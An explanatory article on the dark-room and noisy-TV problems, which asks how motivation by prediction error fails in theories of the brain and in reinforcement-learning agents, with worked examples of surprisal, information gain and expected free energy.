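# The dark-room and noisy-TV problems: how motivation based on prediction error goes wrong

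## What does it mean to be motivated by one's own errors?

The dark-room problem and the noisy-TV problem are two objections to the idea that prediction error can explain or produce motivation. Prediction error is the difference between what a system predicted and what it then observed. Some neuroscientists and philosophers hold that brains work to keep this error small. Critics reply that a creature with no other aim would find a dark, silent room and stay there. Some computer scientists have built agents that are rewarded for prediction errors, since errors often mark places the agent has not yet explored. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, which it will never learn to predict. Other proposals reward an agent for reducing its errors, but the worry is that it would create errors in order to reduce them.

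Neuroscientists, psychologists and machine learning researchers who write about the dark-room and noisy-TV problems use the word "surprise" for different quantities. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) analyses 18 mathematical definitions, but a few are enough to state the problems.

### Prediction error, surprisal and precision

A system that predicts needs some internal account of how its observations come about, called a generative model. A very simple one might predict that a kitchen will be at 20 degrees. If the thermometer reads 17, the error is 3 degrees and the squared error is 9. Squaring makes every error positive and gives large errors far more weight than small ones.

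Many models assign probabilities to outcomes instead of making a single forecast. For these models, the natural measure of error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives snow a probability of 1/8 and it snows, the surprisal is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. An event the forecaster thought certain has a surprisal of 0.

An event can have high surprisal without feeling surprising. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and so a surprisal of 20 bits, but an ordinary mix of heads and tails surprises nobody. In a 2012 dialogue about the dark-room problem, Thornton, Friston and Clark describe the opposite case, in which someone sees a pink elephant in the middle of the room. That percept may be the one that best minimises surprisal, given everything reaching the senses, but it still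 astonishes the person.

Squared error and surprisal go together in one important case. If the model's predictions follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a fixed variance, then

surprisal = (squared error) / (2 × variance) + a constant.

A bigger squared error then always means a bigger surprisal, and Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that no experiment of this kind could show which of the two a brain was tracking.

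The variance in that formula is how widely the model predicts its observations will scatter. Its inverse, precision, sets how much weight an error receives. An error of 2 adds 2 units of surprisal when the variance is 1, but only half a unit when the variance is 4. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) gives the example of driving. On a clear day, a driver should trust a mismatch between the expected bend and the visible one. On a foggy night, the mismatch may be noise, so the driver does better to rely on memory of how the road curves.

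Predictive processing is the theory that brains work by predicting their inputs and minimising prediction error. On this account, higher levels of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, and the errors travel back up and revise the predictions. Active inference is the version in which action also makes predictions come true. On this view, a person reaching for a glass of water first predicts the movement of the arm, and the arm then moves to cancel the error.

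Proponents of active inference usually state the theory in terms of free energy, a computable upper bound on surprisal. Surprisal itself is often too hard to compute exactly, because that requires summing over every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. Free energy equals surprisal plus a penalty for the gap between the system's approximate beliefs about those causes and the exact ones. The penalty is never negative, so free energy never falls below surprisal, and a system that keeps its free energy low keeps its surprisal low too.

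It is still unclear how well these ideas describe real brains. Lao-Rodríguez, Cacciato-Salcedo and Malmierca (2026), in *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions*, say that it remains difficult to connect the mathematics to synapses and circuits. They also warn that the theory becomes hard to falsify when researchers infer precision from the same behaviour that precision is meant to explain. Brain recordings and pupil measurements offer some independent check, but neither measures precision directly.

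### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

Most of the machines in this literature use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its rule for choosing actions. It tries to maximise its total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.60, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

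The reward normally comes from an outside task, as points do in a game, and researchers then call it extrinsic. In many tasks it comes too rarely for the agent to learn anything from it. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must move between rooms and find objects before scoring at all. An agent that explores at random almost never gets that far. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own predictions or experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the usual formula for the total reward, which is the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic one, where β sets the balance between them.

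A pupil who does mathematics homework out of interest has an intrinsic motive, while one who does it for the grade has an extrinsic motive. Aubret and colleagues count hunger as extrinsic, even though it arises inside the body, because the animal acts in order to get food.

Prediction error also differs from *reward* prediction error, the gap between the reward an agent expected and the reward it got. A worker paid the usual wage in unfamiliar banknotes has no reward prediction error but quite a large prediction error.

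Errors have two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, so it remains however much data you collect. For example, a few thousand tosses will settle whether a stranger's coin is biased, but they won't help you predict how a fair coin will land next.

Hou and colleagues treat each observation as a predictable part plus noise. If the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the forecast, the expected squared error splits in the same way:

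expected squared error = (predictable part − forecast)² + variance of the noise.

Prediction error is the sum of the error due to what the agent has not yet learned and the error due to randomness in what it observes. Learning can reduce the first to zero but cannot reduce the second. An agent that monitors only the sum cannot tell whether it has more to learn or is observing noise, which is the root cause of the noisy-TV failure.

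### Five objectives

"Motivated by prediction error" can mean at least five things.

| Objective | What scores best | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Observations that match the prediction | Mainly a theory of brains and organisms |
| High error | Observations that the model got wrong | Mainly a design for machines |
| Falling error (learning progress) | Situations where error is dropping fastest | Both |
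| Information gain | Observations that change beliefs the most | Both |
| Novelty | Situations met rarely or never | Both |

As Thornton and colleagues present it, Friston's free-energy principle extends the drive for low error to all biological systems, from viruses upwards, which must avoid surprisal to stay alive. A few engineers have also built agents that follow this rule.

Rewarding high prediction error is mainly an engineering technique. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that received surprisal as a reward. They explored efficiently on several hard benchmarks, and surprisal outperformed other exploration heuristics on a wide range of tasks. Such a reward makes sense when high error comes from something the agent hasn't yet learned, but much less sense when the error is aleatoric, because more learning can't reduce it.

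Motivation based on falling error depends on how fast the error is dropping, whatever its current level. A pupil who got 60% of the answers wrong last week and 40% this week is making progress, despite still making many errors. In *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) hypothesize that humans and other animals are motivated in this way, and they describe robots that compute their reward from the drop in their own prediction errors.

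Fernández Velasco and Loev use a closely related quantity to explain feelings. On their account, a mental state feels good to the extent that the brain expects its errors to fall, and bad to the extent that it expects them to rise. They give the example of a baffling sentence, "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped", followed by the hint "parachute". For them, the small pleasure of understanding the sentence is the expectation of a rapid fall in error. This is a theory of what feels good, and it becomes a theory of motivation only if we also assume that people act to bring such feelings about.

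Information gain measures the change in an agent's beliefs, whereas learning progress measures the change in its performance. The standard measure of information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, here the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and one toss comes up heads. The surprisal is 1 bit, and the information gain is also 1 bit, because the toss shows which coin it is. If the coin is instead known to be fair, the surprisal of a toss is still 1 bit, but the information gain is 0, because there was nothing left to learn about the coin.

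The divergence is not symmetrical, and authors differ over its direction. Aubret and colleagues measure from the new belief to the old, which gives the 1 bit above. Modirshanechi and colleagues measure from the old belief to the new, which gives an infinite value in the two-headed case because the toss has ruled out something the agent had thought possible. This report uses the new-to-old direction from here on.

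Animals seem to value information for its own sake, at least sometimes. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, which Oudeyer and colleagues recount, monkeys had an even chance of a large or a small reward on each trial. Before the reward arrived, they chose between two targets. One changed into a pattern that showed which reward was coming, and the other into a pattern that showed nothing about it. The choice didn't affect the reward, yet the monkeys came to reliably prefer the informative target. In a later study, monkeys gave up a little juice to get the information. The result fits information gain better than learning progress, because the pattern resolved the uncertainty of that one trial without making the next trial any easier to predict.

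People confuse surprise with novelty more often than with any other objective. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) explains that a system detects novelty by checking its memory for whether it has met something before, whereas surprise requires an expectation and a mismatch with it. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a missing fridge. If someone comes home to find the fridge gone, the kitchen is both novel and surprising. If a flatmate had warned them that the fridge was going for repair, the kitchen would be novel but not surprising.

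Xu and colleagues also tested the distinction on 12 people, who clicked through a maze of ten images in search of a goal image. They first reached it after 118 actions on average, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A preference for rarely seen images explained their search better than a preference for surprise or uncertainty did. When the researchers later swapped two images without telling the participants, surprise helped explain how quickly they relearned the route. The sample is small, and the maze favoured novelty-seeking, because people kept landing on the same few trap images while the images they saw least were nearest the goal. Still, the experiment is evidence that novelty and surprise can play different roles in the same person. Modirshanechi and colleagues speculate that the brain computes several kinds of surprise for different purposes, in which case some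 of these theories need not conflict.

### Degenerate optima and the three rooms

A degenerate optimum is behaviour that scores best on an objective but defeats its purpose. For example, a shop manager told to reduce complaints might remove the complaints box. The manager is optimising the objective correctly, so a cleverer manager would only think of this sooner.

The dark room is the standard example of a degenerate optimum for an agent that seeks low prediction error. Such an optimum is a design fault if the agent is a machine. Nobody set the brain's objective, so the problem for a theory of brains is that it would predict behaviour that animals plainly do not show.

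We can compare the objectives on equal terms in a small imaginary world where an agent can visit any of three rooms. On each visit, it predicts a number, sees the true one, and records the squared error.

- **The dark room.** The number never changes and the agent already knows it. The error is always 0.
- **The noisy TV.** Each visit brings a fresh random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast is 0, every time. Single errors vary, but the mean squared error stays at 1 however often the agent returns.
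- **The puzzle room.** The number follows a pattern that the agent can learn. After n visits the error is 0.9 to the power n, so each visit removes a tenth of whatever error remains.

| Visits already made to the room | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy TV (mean) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Puzzle room | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

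The three-room set-up resembles a diagram by Oudeyer and colleagues, who compared four activities: one already easy to predict, one that stays unpredictable, and two that a learner can master at different speeds. All of the error in the TV room is aleatoric, and all of the error in the puzzle room is epistemic. Before the first visit, the expected error is 1 in both, so the agent cannot tell from the size of the error alone which room it could learn from.

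## Why would a mind that minimises prediction error leave a dark room?

An agent that only minimises prediction error should choose the dark room over the other two, because its error there is 0 on every visit. In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford wrote that the cortex strives for perfect prediction of the world, and he compared this to Nirvana, "when nothing surprises you". Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the dark-room problem to that remark, though Mumford did not mean it as a criticism.

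The usual reference for the problem is the 2012 dialogue by Friston, Thornton and Clark, which borrows its form from the prologue of Arthur Eddington's 1920 book on relativity. Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher.

### The objection

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Everything an animal does serves to minimise surprisal.
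2. Surprisal is lowest where nothing stimulates the senses.
3. An animal should therefore find a dark, silent place and stay there.
4. Animals do not behave like this, and one that did would starve before it could breed.
5. Animals must therefore act for other reasons as well.

To avoid concluding that the mind would stay in the dark room, a defender of predictive processing has to deny either that all action minimises surprisal or that a dark room minimises it.

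An easier reply is to deny that all action minimises surprisal. The brain might also contain simple reward-seeking processes that use no model of the world. Sims suggests that such a process could explain why people and animals often take a small reward now over a larger one later. Hunger could then drive an animal out of the room without involving prediction. But much of the theory's appeal is that it explains perception and action by a single mechanism, and Sims observes that this reply arguably solves the problem by giving up the theory. Most defenders instead deny that dark rooms minimise surprisal.

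Thornton thinks this leads to a dilemma. Surprisal depends on the model that assigns the probabilities, so we need to know where the model comes from. He imagines arriving at a football match where all the players are running around the edge of the pitch. He could adapt by deciding he is at an athletics meeting, but this reduces surprise only if we measure it by the football interpretation he began with. Something has to determine which interpretation is right, and the instruction to reduce surprise can't do that without circularity.

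If theorists can attribute any model they like to an agent, they can always find one under which its behaviour minimised surprisal, so the theory is true by definition. If they instead assume that the agent doesn't really interpret its senses and goes only by how often each raw sensation occurs, the theory makes a definite prediction. The agent should block out its senses or head for the nearest dark room, which almost no animal does.

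### Friston's reply

Friston agrees that surprisal depends on a model, and he thinks this defeats the objection. He distinguishes H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves, from H(s | m), their average surprisal for an agent with model m. H(s) measures only how much the sensations vary, so it is very low in a dark room. The free-energy principle concerns H(s | m), which can be high in the same room. Similarly, a fan who finds a football ground empty receives very little stimulation but is still surprised.

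Friston gives the example of troglophiles, animals that have evolved to live in caves. Their models fit caves, so a dark room would have low surprisal for them. An animal whose ancestors lived in rich and changing surroundings would find the room surprising and leave as soon as it could. In the dialogue, Clark uses "model" to cover the animal's body and the layout of its nervous system as well as its interpretation of the world.

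This reply answers the objection as stated, because it shows that low stimulation is not the same as low surprisal. But it needs something more, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose an agent expects light over darkness by 9 to 1, as if it had already seen light nine times and darkness once. It gives darkness a probability of 1/10, so a dark observation has a surprisal of −ln(0.1) = 2.30 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Light costs only 0.11 nats, so the agent has a good reason to leave. But if it learns from what it sees, each dark observation adds one to its count for darkness. After n of them,

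surprisal of darkness = −ln((1 + n) / (10 + n)).

| Dark observations so far | 0 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of darkness (nats) | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Surprisal of light (nats) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 2.50 |

After eight dark observations, light and darkness are equally surprising. After 100, the surprise is about 0.09 nats for darkness and 2.50 nats for light, so the agent now has a reason to stay in the dark room.

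Staying in the dark room is even the better policy overall. The first 100 dark observations produce 29.1 nats of surprise in total. In a world that is light nine times in ten, 100 observations produce at least 32.5 nats on average, because the occasional darkness remains surprising. A stronger initial expectation of light only delays the result. An agent that starts with counts of 9,000 for light and 1,000 for dark needs 8,000 dark observations before darkness is no more surprising than light.

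If the agent never revised its expectation, 100 dark observations would produce 230 nats of surprise, and it would do far better to leave. Friston's reply therefore works only if the agent has at least one expectation that stays the same however long it spends in the room.

### Expectations that do not adapt

The standard answer is that evolution supplies such expectations, so humans predict food, water and warmth whatever their circumstances. Clark (2015), in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, admits that this looks plainly false, since people in a famine may well predict that they will go hungry. He suggests that they consciously expect no food while some part of the brain cannot help expecting it, and he calls this unconscious expectation a "fossilized or sedimented" prediction.

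But Clark doubts that these are predictions at all. He thinks they are more like the skin's ability to heal, a fixed feature of the body that helps the animal fit its surroundings. He prefers to treat them as a background against which the actual predicting happens. Clark says the simple dark-room worry disappears on either description. But if the background is what makes the animal leave the room, minimising prediction error explains less of its motivation than it was supposed to.

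Sims explains why it is hard for an innate expectation of food to be a belief in the brain's model and also resist revision. If it is a belief like any other, prediction error should revise it. A fixed fact about the body, such as the animal's metabolism, would resist revision, but then someone has to explain how that fact enters the brain's calculations.

Sims looks for an answer in the wider free-energy principle, which also treats chemical processes outside the brain as a kind of inference. Cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. Their internal clock keeps a cycle of roughly 24 hours even without outside cues. If they are photosynthesising when the clock is set to night, phosphate builds up and resets the clock. On this reading, the cycle is an expectation and the phosphate is an error signal. The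 example shows that a body can hold an "expectation" that persists when the evidence for it stops, as Friston's reply requires, but it doesn't show that calling the cycle an expectation explains anything the chemistry leaves out.

Baltieri and Buckley think the dark-room paradox comes mainly from the long-standing but mistaken belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. They reached this conclusion in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (2019), which used a simulated agent to study the problem. Their earlier paper, *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), described another simulated agent that behaved adaptively even though its simple model bore little resemblance to its environment.

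The calculation above supports this diagnosis. The agent came to prefer the dark because it kept correcting its model until the model was accurate. An agent whose model need not be accurate can keep expecting light forever. But an expectation that need not match the world is hard to distinguish from a goal. For example, most of us would call a thermostat's setting of 20 degrees its target, though we could also call it a prediction that is wrong by 8 degrees when the room is at 12.

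### Is the theory true by definition?

Sims divides the dark-room problem into three. The "negative" problem, the one Friston's reply addresses, is why animals do not avoid stimulation altogether. The "positive" problem is why they also play, explore and seize unexpected opportunities. The "triviality" problem is whether the theory has any empirical content if its proponents can attribute any expectation to an animal.

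In the dialogue, Thornton illustrates the triviality problem with four imaginary robot cameras that film football matches. All four minimise surprise but differ in how they assign probabilities. Each sees a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its image.

- MIN1 models how light falls on solid objects. It finds the blob mildly surprising and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view.
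- MIN2 goes by the statistics of the image itself, in which blobs are normal, and does nothing.
- MIN3 finds plain patches of colour improbable. It wanders off until it discovers a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 understands football much as people do. It realises that a pink elephant is standing on the pitch and flees.

"Minimise surprise" is compatible with all four behaviours, and Thornton could have gone on inventing cameras indefinitely.

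Friston and Clark both reply that selection would narrow the choice, since only cameras that worked would survive. Friston also holds that for any environment, exactly one model has the lowest free energy. Clark isn't convinced, because many species share a wood, each adapted in its own way, and he does not see what it would mean for one of them to be the optimal inhabitant.

Friston concedes that part of his position is a deliberate tautology: "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist." He compares it to the idea that the fittest survive, which is also close to a definition. He adds that the free-energy principle explains *how* organisms keep surprisal low and implies that adaptive agents must make inferences from their senses. Klein replies that this is undoubtedly true but hardly controversial.

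The comparison with natural selection helps Friston only up to a point. Biologists use the general idea to build detailed causal accounts of how particular traits spread, and these accounts can be wrong. Clark similarly says in his replies to readers that he cannot see how to test the general scheme of predictive processing, but that researchers can test specific proposals about how the brain carries it out.

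In a passage that Sims quotes, Klein argues that tautologies give us reasons to believe things but do not explain why things happen. He regards the free-energy principle as an idealisation like the frictionless plane, literally false but sometimes useful. He also objects to equating existence with adaptation. A change in the environment that made an animal sterile would leave it alive but badly adapted, and the principle barely addresses reproduction.

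The triviality charge is fair against the general principle, as Friston more or less accepts, but not against a specific hypothesis, such as that a certain animal expects light at odds of 9 to 1 and never revises those odds. An experiment could refute that hypothesis if the experimenter can measure the expectation in some way other than watching whether the animal leaves.

### The 2020 exchange

Sun and Firestone reopened the argument in May 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They begin with the reply that occurs to most people, that anyone in a dark room would eventually get hungry and go out for food. Klein had already answered this. Hunger creates an error only for an agent that expects not to be hungry, and hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." If the agent correctly predicts how hungry it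 will be each hour, its hunger produces no error, so minimising error gives it no reason to eat.

Friston proposed a more general version of that idea in 2013. In his version, people make predictions about themselves as well as about the world, and they predict that they do not spend their time in dark rooms. Sitting in one would then cause a large error, which they could remove by leaving. Sun and Firestone grant that this solves the problem as posed, but they think its drawbacks are too serious.

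They compare it to a dispute over behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement, roughly the effect of reward on later behaviour, could explain everything people do. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any apparent reward, such as talking to themselves or imitating the sound of a car. Skinner answered that people find these things rewarding and so reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing.

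Sun and Firestone think self-prediction faces the same dilemma. On this account, we dance because we predict we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict we will do good deeds. They think that either people don't really have all these predictions, or the theory can supply a prediction to explain any behaviour.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious inferences* that leaving the room raises error for a while but reduces it in the long run, an argument that the next section examines. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* by defending the appeal to built-in expectations. They argue that an agent must be optimistic to act. Its model may include an expectation of adequate glucose that persists throughout a famine and drives the agent to look for food.

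On this account, the precision of an expectation determines whether it works as a goal or as a belief. Some expectations about the body have high precision from birth. Other expectations acquire it through habit, or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than the bodily expectation of being fed. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz and then does badly may lower the precision of that expectation, which turns it from a goal into an ordinary belief that evidence can change.

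Their evidence is mostly indirect. Patients who confidently expect pain relief from a placebo often get some, and the effect reaches as far as the spinal cord. Experimenters can change the size of the effect by changing how confident the patients are. This shows that confident expectations can alter the body's responses, but not that people eat because they predict being fed.

An agent whose expectations have very high precision will also hardly notice when it is short of food. Suppose it expects a glucose level of 5 but its senses give a reading of 3. If it combines the two in proportion to their precision, and the expectation has 99 times the precision of the reading, it will conclude that its glucose is (99 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 100 = 4.98. Klein makes a related point in a note. If we perceive just the brain's best prediction, and predicting a goal moves us towards it, then we act because we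 hallucinate that we have already succeeded, which he thinks absurd. Persistent evidence would also lower the agent's expectation, as it did in the dark room. After 99 independent readings of 3, its estimate falls to 4.

A defender can avoid both results by keeping the level the agent expects separate from its estimate of the actual level. The agent then has one number for how things are and another for how they should be, and these look a lot like a belief and a desire.

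In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer the optimism reply by adding to the dark room a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. This "Homeostatic Room" meets every bodily expectation, yet it seems unlikely that anyone would want to stay. Defenders could add further optimistic expectations, about seeing friends or going on hikes, but what counts as optimistic depends on what the person wants. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, while someone else might predict a feast. Sun and Firestone conclude that calling a prediction optimistic tacitly assumes the desires that the theory was meant to do without.

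Van de Cruys and colleagues could drop the word and speak only of precise expectations, whose precision comes from evolution, habit and upbringing. This would remove the circularity in the definition. It would also make the theory testable, since researchers can check whether those sources produce the goals people actually have.

The pessimistic-prediction problem is harder to avoid. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who predicts from experience, before an evening out, that they will drink too much. People in this position often take less cash or ask their friends to keep an eye on them. But if predictions are self-fulfilling, this one should make the person drink more, and the friends, who now also predict heavy drinking, should encourage it. Similarly, someone who predicts a stock-market crash does not usually try to cause one.

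The stock-market case has a fairly good answer. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that action comes from precise predictions about the body's own movements, and a forecast about share prices is not one of those. The drinker's case is harder, because drinking consists of bodily movements and habit should have made the prediction of it precise. The resolution to stay sober must somehow be even more precise. The theory allows for that, perhaps through the influence of family or friends. But unless we can measure precision beforehand, we learn which prediction was more precise only by seeing what the person does, and "more precise" comes to mean "what the person wanted more".

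Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, a short note on the exchange, questions the mechanism. In the standard version of the theory, only errors travel up through the brain. Klein's example is a person who opens the front door and finds an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain must guess repeatedly. If the signal is rich enough to specify the elephant, the brain could have sent that description in the first place. Guessing is slow, and an animal with a lion approaching has little time. Klein accepts that error signals are efficient for some jobs, such as motor control, but argues that a formula that fits behaviour may not describe how the brain produces it.

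### What the successful reply costs

None of this explains why an animal would do more than meet its expectations, which is Sims's "positive" problem. Sims quotes the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should turn down a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be improbable for her. Sims replies that the woman also has a deeper expectation of obtaining resources, which outweighs her experience of poverty. This correctly implies that she should accept the ticket, but only because the deeper expectation doesn't depend on her experience and favours whatever would be good for her.

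Expectations that ignore experience also cause problems. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe Klein's argument about thirst in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. For thirst to make an agent drink, the agent must hold firmly to the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". Otherwise, it could remove the error by giving up the prediction instead of drinking. But if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it ought to give up the prediction at once. The theory could add an exception for contaminated water, but it would then need others for religious fasts, hunger strikes and so on without end. An agent with separate beliefs and desires can adapt much more easily, because it can stop wanting the water without changing its other beliefs.

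Junker and colleagues think that the literature treats two theories as one. The first, which they call optimistic, has only predictions, some of which resist revision. In the second, which they call preference predictive processing, an agent scores each plan by how well it would reduce uncertainty and bring about preferred outcomes. Such an agent can believe that it is in a dark room and prefer to be somewhere else, so it has something very like a desire. Defenders must therefore either keep a theory with only predictions, which explains less of human action, or explain more of it with a theory that includes desires.

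Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that the designer normally has to fix an agent's preferences in advance, which amounts to writing a reward function. They had simulated agents cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. All the agents followed the same free-energy objective and differed only in their preferences. When the preferences specified an exact square for each step, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. When they specified only the final square, the agents learned more slowly and kept making mistakes, but explored more of the grid.

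An active inference agent will leave a dark room if its designer has given it a strong enough preference for being elsewhere. With the same objective but a preference for darkness, it would stay. This is not much of a problem for engineers, who routinely choose goals for their machines. But nobody chose an animal's preferences, so a theory of animals has to explain where those preferences came from, and minimising prediction error does not explain this by itself.

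## Does planning to reduce uncertainty solve the dark-room problem?

In their reply to Sun and Firestone, Seth and colleagues argue that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long run has to explore now, because what it learns outside the dark room helps it predict and control what it will sense later. They grant that this may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

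Planning further ahead isn't enough by itself to solve the dark-room problem. In the example of the three imaginary rooms, the dark room never produces any error, while the puzzle room's shrinking errors add up to 10 in the long run. An agent that only tries to minimize total error should therefore stay in the dark room however far ahead it plans.

Exploring lowers the total error only if the dark room will also cause errors. Suppose the agent gets hungry there and never stops expecting to be fed, which adds an error of 0.5 per visit, and the puzzle room contains food. Over 16 visits, the total error is 8.00 in the dark room and 8.15 in the puzzle room. Over 17 visits, the totals are 8.50 and 8.33. An agent that plans 17 visits ahead will therefore leave the dark room, while one that plans 16 ahead will stay.

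Seth and colleagues refer to "long temporal horizons" but do not say how long. A designer can't simply make the horizon very long, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. With four actions available at each step, there are more than a million ten-step plans.

Besides total error, their argument relies on the claim that agents minimise *expected* free energy, a score for plans that explicitly counts information gain in a plan's favour.

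### The formula and the two doors

For a single future step, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the score as

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

or, in words, preference cost minus information gain. The symbols mean the following:

- π is a plan, meaning a sequence of actions.
- o is an observation the agent might make if it followed the plan.
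- x is a hidden state of the world, which the agent can only infer.
- p̃(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to o. The tilde marks a distribution that leans towards what the agent wants.
- Q(x | π) is what the agent would believe about x under the plan before it observes o, and Q(x | o) is what it would believe afterwards.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new belief to the old one.
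- E is the average over everything the agent predicts it might encounter under the plan.

The agent adds up G over all the steps to its horizon and favours plans with a low total.

Suppose food is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Before choosing a door, the agent can look either at a sign that points to the food or at a blank wall. The sign would raise its belief in one door from 1/2 to 1, a gain of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. It would learn nothing from the wall. If the agent has equal preferences for the three things it might see (a sign pointing left, a sign pointing right and a wall), each has a preference penalty of ln 3 = 1.10. The sign therefore scores 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41 and the wall scores 1.10, so the agent looks at the sign, which has the lower score. An agent in a dark room would leave for the same reason, provided it was uncertain about something outside and had no strong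 preference for darkness.

The sign also helps the agent find food. If its preferences give 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none, opening a door at random has an average penalty (the negative log of the preference) of 1.20, while opening the right one has a penalty of 0.11. An agent that cared only about food would look at the sign if its planning accounted for using what it saw to choose a door. The information term matters most for agents whose planning ignores that they can act on what they see.

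*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) tested almost the same situation with simulated agents. One arm of a small maze held a reward, and a cue at a side location showed which arm. Agents whose objective included information terms visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Agents with either of two other objectives, which had the same preferences but no information terms, never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes, about as often as by guessing.

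The information term was less reliable in a second maze, where movement could be random and the agent could settle for a small safe reward. A standard expected-free-energy planner visited the cue in only 66% of episodes. It scored each fixed sequence of actions separately, so it couldn't account for the fact that it would choose its later actions after seeing the cue. In a larger grid with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded 89% of the time with or without the information terms, because they found both just by moving around.

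### Does the information term follow from minimising free energy?

Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises "naturally" from the mathematics. If so, the theory would explain why animals are curious, but if a theorist has to add the term, the theory assumes curiosity. A derivation by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who wrote that reply with Seth, is much less favourable to the claim.

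They start from ordinary free energy, which applies to an observation the agent has already made:

F = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p(o, x)].

Here p(o, x) is the agent's generative model. To extend this to the future, they average over the observations the agent might make and replace p with the preference-biased p̃. They call the result the free energy of the future (FEF) and compare it with expected free energy (EFE):

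FEF = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

EFE = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)].

The only difference is that FEF uses the agent's belief after the observation and EFE uses its belief before. Subtracting one from the other gives

FEF − EFE = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln Q(x | π)] = information gain.

Expected free energy (EFE) is the free energy of the future (FEF) minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that EFE contains the information term "by construction". They also show that FEF is an upper bound on expected surprisal, just as ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. EFE is usually lower than expected surprisal, so an agent can lower its EFE without lowering its surprisal.

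"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" argues that an agent minimising the free energy of the future (FEF) would try to meet its preferences while learning as little as possible. The door example shows that whether it does so depends on what p̃ contains.

| What p̃ contains | Score | Sign | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal preferences for the three sights | FEF | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Equal preferences for the three sights | EFE | 0.41 | 1.10 |
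| The agent's own predictions for each plan | FEF | 0.69 | 0 |
| The agent's own predictions for each plan | EFE | 0 | 0 |

With equal preferences, the sign and the wall have the same FEF, so subtracting the information gain makes the sign the better choice. If p̃ contains only the agent's own predictions, the sign's FEF is ln 2 higher than the wall's because the agent can't predict which way the sign will point. Subtracting the information gain then only makes the two equal. So even with the information term, the agent has no reason to look at the sign unless its preferences differ from its predictions.

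Millidge and colleagues accept the use of expected free energy in practice, because information gain shrinks as the agent learns, which closes the gap between the two quantities, and because early exploration may bring more reward in the end. They point out that engineers justify curiosity bonuses in the same way. They also propose a different objective, in which the agent minimises the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it desires. The same information term follows from that objective, but the objective starts from desired futures.

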